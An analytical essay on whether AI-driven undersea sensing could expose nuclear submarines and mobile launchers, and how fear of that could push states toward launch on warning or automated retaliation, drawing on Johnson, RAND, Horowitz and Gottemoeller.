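China appears to be moving faster. It paraded two very large underwater drones in September 2025, although Jones says outsiders cannot tell whether they are operational or meant to mislead. China is also developing a sensor network called Transparent Ocean. Horowitz describes a network of cabled seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, with an AI system that would combine their data. Chinese military writers call this AI system the "Deep Blue Brain". Cables avoid much of the difficulty of communicating under water, but they work best close to home. Horowitz found the network still in research and prototyping. He expects it to threaten American submarines in the seas near China over time, but thinks AI is unlikely to make the whole ocean transparent.

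In December 2025 Ukraine used an underwater drone to attack a Russian Kilo-class submarine in the Black Sea. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute told O'Connor that the United States could learn from the attack. But the Kilo is a diesel-electric attack submarine and the Black Sea is nearly enclosed, so the attack is weak evidence that drones could find a missile submarine in the open ocean.

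### Whether the ocean will become transparent

In *AI below the waterline*, a September 2026 Brookings report, Jones and David Victor argue that the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent "for now". Underwater physics sharply limits AI-driven "kill webs", networks that link many sensors and weapons, so stealth will matter more than connectivity, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). A drone in the air can send its data instantly by radio, but seawater absorbs most radio signals within metres. Sound carries data slowly and can give away the sender. An underwater drone can surface to use its radio, but it stops listening at depth while it is there. AI on board can reduce how much data the drone has to send, but the drone must still report what it finds to a distant commander.

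Other analysts expect submarines to become much easier to find. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned in *Transparent Oceans?* that new detection methods might prove impossible to counter. Asia Times reports that David Stupples, an engineer, thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. The case for this rests partly on methods that do not use sound. Satellites could look for ripples, and Asia Times suggests that new quantum magnetometers could overcome the short range of older magnetic detectors. Sanchez, however, found that neither quantum nor space-based sensors improve detection. Chinese articles have gone further than Stupples, suggesting that a system of this kind could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reply that this would take several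 layers of connected sensors.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, takes a position in between. He does not expect new sonar alone to make the oceans transparent, but he thinks American submarines near hostile coasts could reveal themselves once they start firing. This is a bigger danger for attack submarines, which fight throughout a war, than for missile submarines, which can stay silent until they receive an order to retaliate.

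The possibility that AI will speed up the science itself is the hardest to rule out. A paper from the AI company OpenAI presents a thought experiment, not a forecast, in which by 2030 AI is making undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Ten years at that rate would bring a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines makes its first deployment. Submarines designed now have to stay hidden for decades, and today's sensors are a poor guide to what they will face.

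Faster research would also help the side hiding its submarines, for instance by making them quieter. Stefanick expects new technology to protect missile submarines more quickly than it threatens them, because a country can install and maintain sensors far more easily in its own waters than across an ocean. He thinks these submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. His reasoning depends on the two sides advancing at a similar pace, so a country that fell far behind in AI could not rely on this conclusion.

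## How doubts about survival could weaken deterrence

Johnson thinks better search technology could weaken deterrence even if launchers and submarines can still hide, because governments act on what they believe about their forces. A state that wrongly believes its rival can find its missiles may take the same risks as it would if the rival could find them.

### From detection to dangerous choices

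Johnson argues that when a state sees its rival acquire drones, sensors and software that might find its hidden weapons, it becomes less sure that enough of those weapons would survive an attack. It looks for ways to make retaliation certain again, and some of the quickest make nuclear war more likely. In a crisis, it may then feel use-it-or-lose-it pressure, the temptation to fire its weapons before an enemy can destroy them.

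In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Johnson lists what a state might do if it doubted that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. It could launch on warning, which means firing as soon as radars or satellites report incoming missiles. It could drop a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, put its forces on higher alert or build more weapons. It could also develop AI or automate retaliation, and in the extreme case let machines decide when to launch. Launching on warning works even if the enemy has located every missile, because the missiles have left by the time the enemy's warheads land, but it gives leaders only minutes to tell an attack from a false alarm.

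The list leaves out the safer response of hiding the weapons better. The Soviet navy did this when it moved its missile submarines to defended waters, and nobody had to fire sooner as a result. Insecurity alone therefore doesn't explain why a state would choose a dangerous posture. It might do so because it can change its launch orders much faster than it can build a quieter submarine.

### How much depends on perception

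Johnson states his claim about perception in two ways. Early in his *Strategic Studies Quarterly* article, he writes that what a state believes about its rival matters as much as what the rival can do. In the conclusion, he writes that AI's effect will probably depend on perceptions "rather than actual capability". Taken literally, this much stronger version would make it irrelevant whether any sensor can find a submarine. The earlier version is easier to defend, because what governments believe about weapons usually depends partly on what the weapons can do.

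Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn made a very similar claim in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), a RAND paper that Johnson cites. They wrote that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends "as much or more" on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can actually do. They thought a tracking system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. Specialists at their workshops agreed that the riskiest time comes just after a new capability appears, when errors are likely and its limits are still unclear.

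The paper grew out of three workshops in 2017, whose participants disagreed about much else. Some thought finding hidden launchers would be too hard for AI even in 2040. Others expected the launchers' owner to fool the software, which could restore the owner's confidence in its forces. The claim about perception therefore began as expert judgement, which the workshops did not test against how governments had behaved.

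Geist and Lohn describe a plausible way for fear for the launchers' survival to start. In RAND's calculations, an attacker whose missiles took ten minutes to arrive would need three 475-kiloton warheads to cover the area one launcher could reach in that time. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would be enough, and conventional weapons might work from a few minutes away. An attacker would therefore want to move its weapons close to the launchers. The other side would probably notice the move and could conclude that it had to fire its missiles or lose them, even if the attacker only meant to apply pressure.

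### Why small arsenals have most to fear

If a state has 20 mobile launchers, and an attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one independently of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. The attacker would face at least one surviving launcher nearly two times in three, so it could not be confident of success. But the defender would expect only one launcher to survive, and that one might never receive an order to fire. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying all 20, the attacker would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of destroying each.

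The same attack on 100 launchers would leave five on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be 0.6 per cent. This is why Johnson worries most about states with small arsenals facing much stronger rivals. But he adds in an endnote that this kind of escalation would be unlikely if an adversary had no autonomous weapons of its own. He does not explain why such a state would be less afraid of losing its missiles.

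A government could also misjudge the odds in this example. If the attack had only a 50 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, ten of the 20 would survive on average, and the chance of losing them all would be about one in a million. A government that believed the figure was 95 per cent would still prepare for only one to survive.

The assumption of independence also matters a great deal. If the attacker relied on a single AI system to combine all its data, the system might find every launcher or be fooled about every launcher. In the extreme case, the attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 20 and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors would still be one, but the attacker's chance of destroying every launcher would rise from 36 to 95 per cent.

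A frightened state would still have little reason to strike first. With 20 launchers it could not disarm a large nuclear power, so the enemy would retaliate. If its leaders rated the harm from suffering a first strike at 100 and the harm from starting the war at 95, striking first would make sense only when they were more than 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming. They might accept lower odds if they hoped that a limited strike would stop the war. Otherwise, fear is more likely to push them towards launching on warning, and the main danger is a false alarm that makes them nearly certain of an attack.

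### China and the captured drone

China is Johnson's main example. Johnson imagines American underwater drones that threaten only China's attack submarines. Chinese commanders might still fear for their missile submarines, because that fleet is new and small. Johnson also argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* that the United States would have a strong incentive in a war to attack China's mobile land-based missiles and their command systems. Those systems probably serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so Beijing could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear first strike.

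According to Johnson, Chinese analysts generally assume that the United States wants to undermine China's deterrent with conventional weapons and missile defences. He also reports that Beijing worries more about its warning systems missing an American attack than about false alarms, which would make launching on warning especially risky for China. Yet Johnson describes Chinese strategists as highly confident that their no-first-use pledge will keep a conventional war from turning nuclear. He considers this confidence dangerous because it could blind leaders to escalation. Leaders can fear for their missiles and still overestimate their control over a war, but such strong faith in the pledge also gives them less reason to drop it.

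In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. Washington called the seizure unlawful, and China returned the drone after several days of argument. Johnson reports different Chinese reasons for the seizure in two articles. In an endnote to one, he writes that Chinese reports attributed it to a perceived threat to China's missile submarines, but he names no such report. In the other, he says China called the drone a hazard to navigation, and he uses the incident to show how unclear rules for new technology can cause a confrontation in disputed waters.

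Only the first account supports the claim about perception, and it is the only one without a source. Even if it is right, China responded by seizing a drone and returning it, a much smaller step than changing its nuclear posture. Johnson concedes that testing his scenario would require a better understanding of how the Chinese think about their weapons and escalation.

### The fictional "flash war"

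In his 2022 essay, Johnson uses an imaginary war over Taiwan in 2025 to show how AI could speed up a crisis. In this scenario, which is not a forecast, both governments rely on AI systems to assess threats and recommend responses, and both have deployed them without finishing the tests.

At 06:30 a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. Disinformation and cyberattacks follow, and by 07:15 China's mobile nuclear launchers are on the move. The American system rates this activity as an impending threat and recommends a show of force, so the White House orders a bomber flight over the Taiwan Strait. The Chinese system detects heavier American military communications, raises its estimate of the danger and recommends a preemptive conventional strike on American bases. Chinese leaders, afraid of a disarming strike, agree at 07:50. Five minutes later the American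 system recommends a limited nuclear strike, and the exchange that follows kills millions.

The launchers matter because their movements are ambiguous. A crew that leaves its base to hide can look as if it is preparing to fire. Software that reports the movement within minutes may only help leaders misread it sooner. In the story, 40 minutes pass between the launchers' movements and the recommendation to use nuclear weapons.

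People approve the attacks throughout, but they mostly follow the software's recommendations. Wargames at RAND, which Johnson describes in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, tentatively found less risk of escalation when people made most of the decisions. People took more time and were better at reading an opponent's signals. They would lose much of that advantage if they approved each recommendation within five minutes.

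The scenario fits only part of Johnson's argument. It illustrates misreading and haste better than it illustrates a weak state firing its nuclear missiles to avoid losing them. China, which fears for its arsenal, attacks with conventional weapons, and the system that recommends using nuclear weapons belongs to the side with the more secure force. Neither side uses AI to track and target launchers.

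### Reasons to expect restraint

AI could also make retaliation more certain. In the 2022 essay, Johnson says AI could give commanders a clearer picture of events and more time to decide. Geist and Lohn add that more reliable warning systems would reduce the risk of launching in response to a false alarm. Better intelligence could also reassure rivals that nobody was preparing a strike, but only if all of them had similar access to it, had good reason to trust it and meant no harm.

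In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Johnson considers these conditions improbable in a world of dissatisfied nuclear powers. This is a good reply to the hope that shared intelligence would calm everyone, but it does not answer the point about warning systems, which a state can improve without its rival's cooperation. Johnson's reply to that point is that if China detected an American hypersonic missile earlier, it still might not know whether the warhead was nuclear or what the target was, so it would have more time to fear the worst.

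Johnson accepts that uncertainty might also make governments more careful, since an adversary unsure of what an AI system can do may hold back. He replies that the weaker side might then hand decisions to machines to make its threats more frightening. That side would struggle to prove this before a crisis, and a threat that the enemy doesn't know about cannot deter. This is a sound objection to secret automation, but it does not show that uncertainty generally makes governments reckless.

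Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, launchers and silos at the same time, with no chance to rehearse. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The defender can also use cheap countermeasures such as netting over roads, decoys and faster launchers.

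Their argument is mainly about whether an attacker believes an attack is worthwhile, while Johnson's is about a defender who may fear an attack that nobody would dare to launch. Winter-Levy agrees with Johnson on this, and told 80,000 Hours that fear could lead states to build more warheads, drive their launchers faster, cut radio contact with crews or let junior commanders decide when to fire. These steps might keep retaliation possible but make accidents more likely.

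Winter-Levy also points out that a rival can see new seabed sensors but might not notice when software gets much better at analysing data the United States already collects. China might therefore overestimate the danger from a sensor network that barely works and underestimate the danger from software that works very well. In the second case, it would feel no pressure to fire early, but its deterrent would be weaker than it thought.

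Horowitz expects that the more confident a state is in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to automate in ways that speed up escalation. Johnson makes much the same prediction and names China, North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia as the states most inclined to automate. Horowitz is less pessimistic because armed forces want systems that work and leaders dislike giving up control. He notes that China, France, Britain and the United States have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. China's statement counts somewhat against Johnson's prediction, though such a promise is easy to make in peacetime and doesn't rule out launching on warning.

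### What governments could agree on

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START treaty with Russia for the United States, makes the most pessimistic technical forecast. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), she expects the nuclear powers to lose the ability to hide their forces at about the same time, in 20 to 25 years. She thinks this shared weakness could give them a reason to cooperate.

Deterrence works when both sides' cities are vulnerable but their weapons are not, so Gottemoeller's suggestion that it might be stabilising if everyone were equally vulnerable seems doubtful. If each side could destroy the other's weapons, each would gain by moving first and would know that its rival had the same incentive. She herself says that there would be the same pressure to fire hidden forces early as there is now with missiles in silos.

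Her proposed remedies don't depend on that suggestion. Governments could agree not to target one another's retaliatory forces, exchange information about them, set up secure lines between leaders, and limit some weapons or technologies. A promise not to target submarines would be hard to check because it concerns war plans and software. Geist and Lohn propose keeping weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance from mobile launchers, which inspectors could verify more easily. This rule would address the fear directly but do nothing about missiles that can reach the launchers from far away.

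Johnson's proposals deal mostly with accidents. At a seminar for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, he recommended better protection against cyberattack, authentication codes for launch orders and safeguards to contain errors, according to NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*. Only his fourth proposal, for talks and possible arms control agreements, could reassure a state that its rival was not trying to locate its missiles.

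### What evidence could test the claim

A claim about perception can easily be made to fit any outcome, since fear can explain why a state puts its missiles on alert and caution caused by uncertainty can explain why it does nothing. A fair test requires predicting which states will react and how. On Johnson's account, the states with the least secure forces should be the quickest to automate or to launch on warning after learning that a rival has become better at searching for their weapons. The best evidence would be records of what leaders told one another, because they may exaggerate their fears in public to win concessions. If insecure states mostly responded by hiding their weapons better, that would count against his account.

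Existing nuclear postures do not fit well with the idea that states prepare to launch on warning because they fear losing their forces. The United States and Russia have the largest arsenals and keep land-based missiles ready to launch under attack, while China long relied on retaliating afterwards with a much smaller force, as Gottemoeller describes. However, launching on warning also requires good radars and satellites, so China may have feared for its forces but lacked the means to launch them in time.

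There is some evidence from the Cold War that software can make a government more fearful. Johnson describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to warn of an American first strike. Officials often gave it biased data, and its results made the Kremlin more afraid. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. Horowitz recounts that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors the system had malfunctioned. Neither case involved a new way of finding hidden missiles, but they show the danger Johnson describes and how human judgement can contain it.

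Russia provides the closest thing to a documented change in posture. According to Geist and Lohn, Moscow planned around 2000 to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It later began developing a new silo missile, the Sarmat, which would probably have to launch during an attack to be sure of surviving. Geist and Lohn write that Russian fears that the United States could find the mobile missiles "seem to have" changed Moscow's thinking, but they quote no Russian leader giving that reason. Russia already had missiles that could launch under attack, so the Sarmat extended an existing practice.

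China's behaviour is harder to interpret. In 2021 analysts found that it was building more than 100 new missile silos. Gottemoeller reports that many experts wondered whether China was trying to match the American and Russian arsenals. Silos are easy to find, so building them would make little sense as a response to better surveillance unless China also meant to launch on warning or to build more targets than an attacker could hit. Fear of losing its mobile missiles could explain the silos, but so could a wish for equal status.
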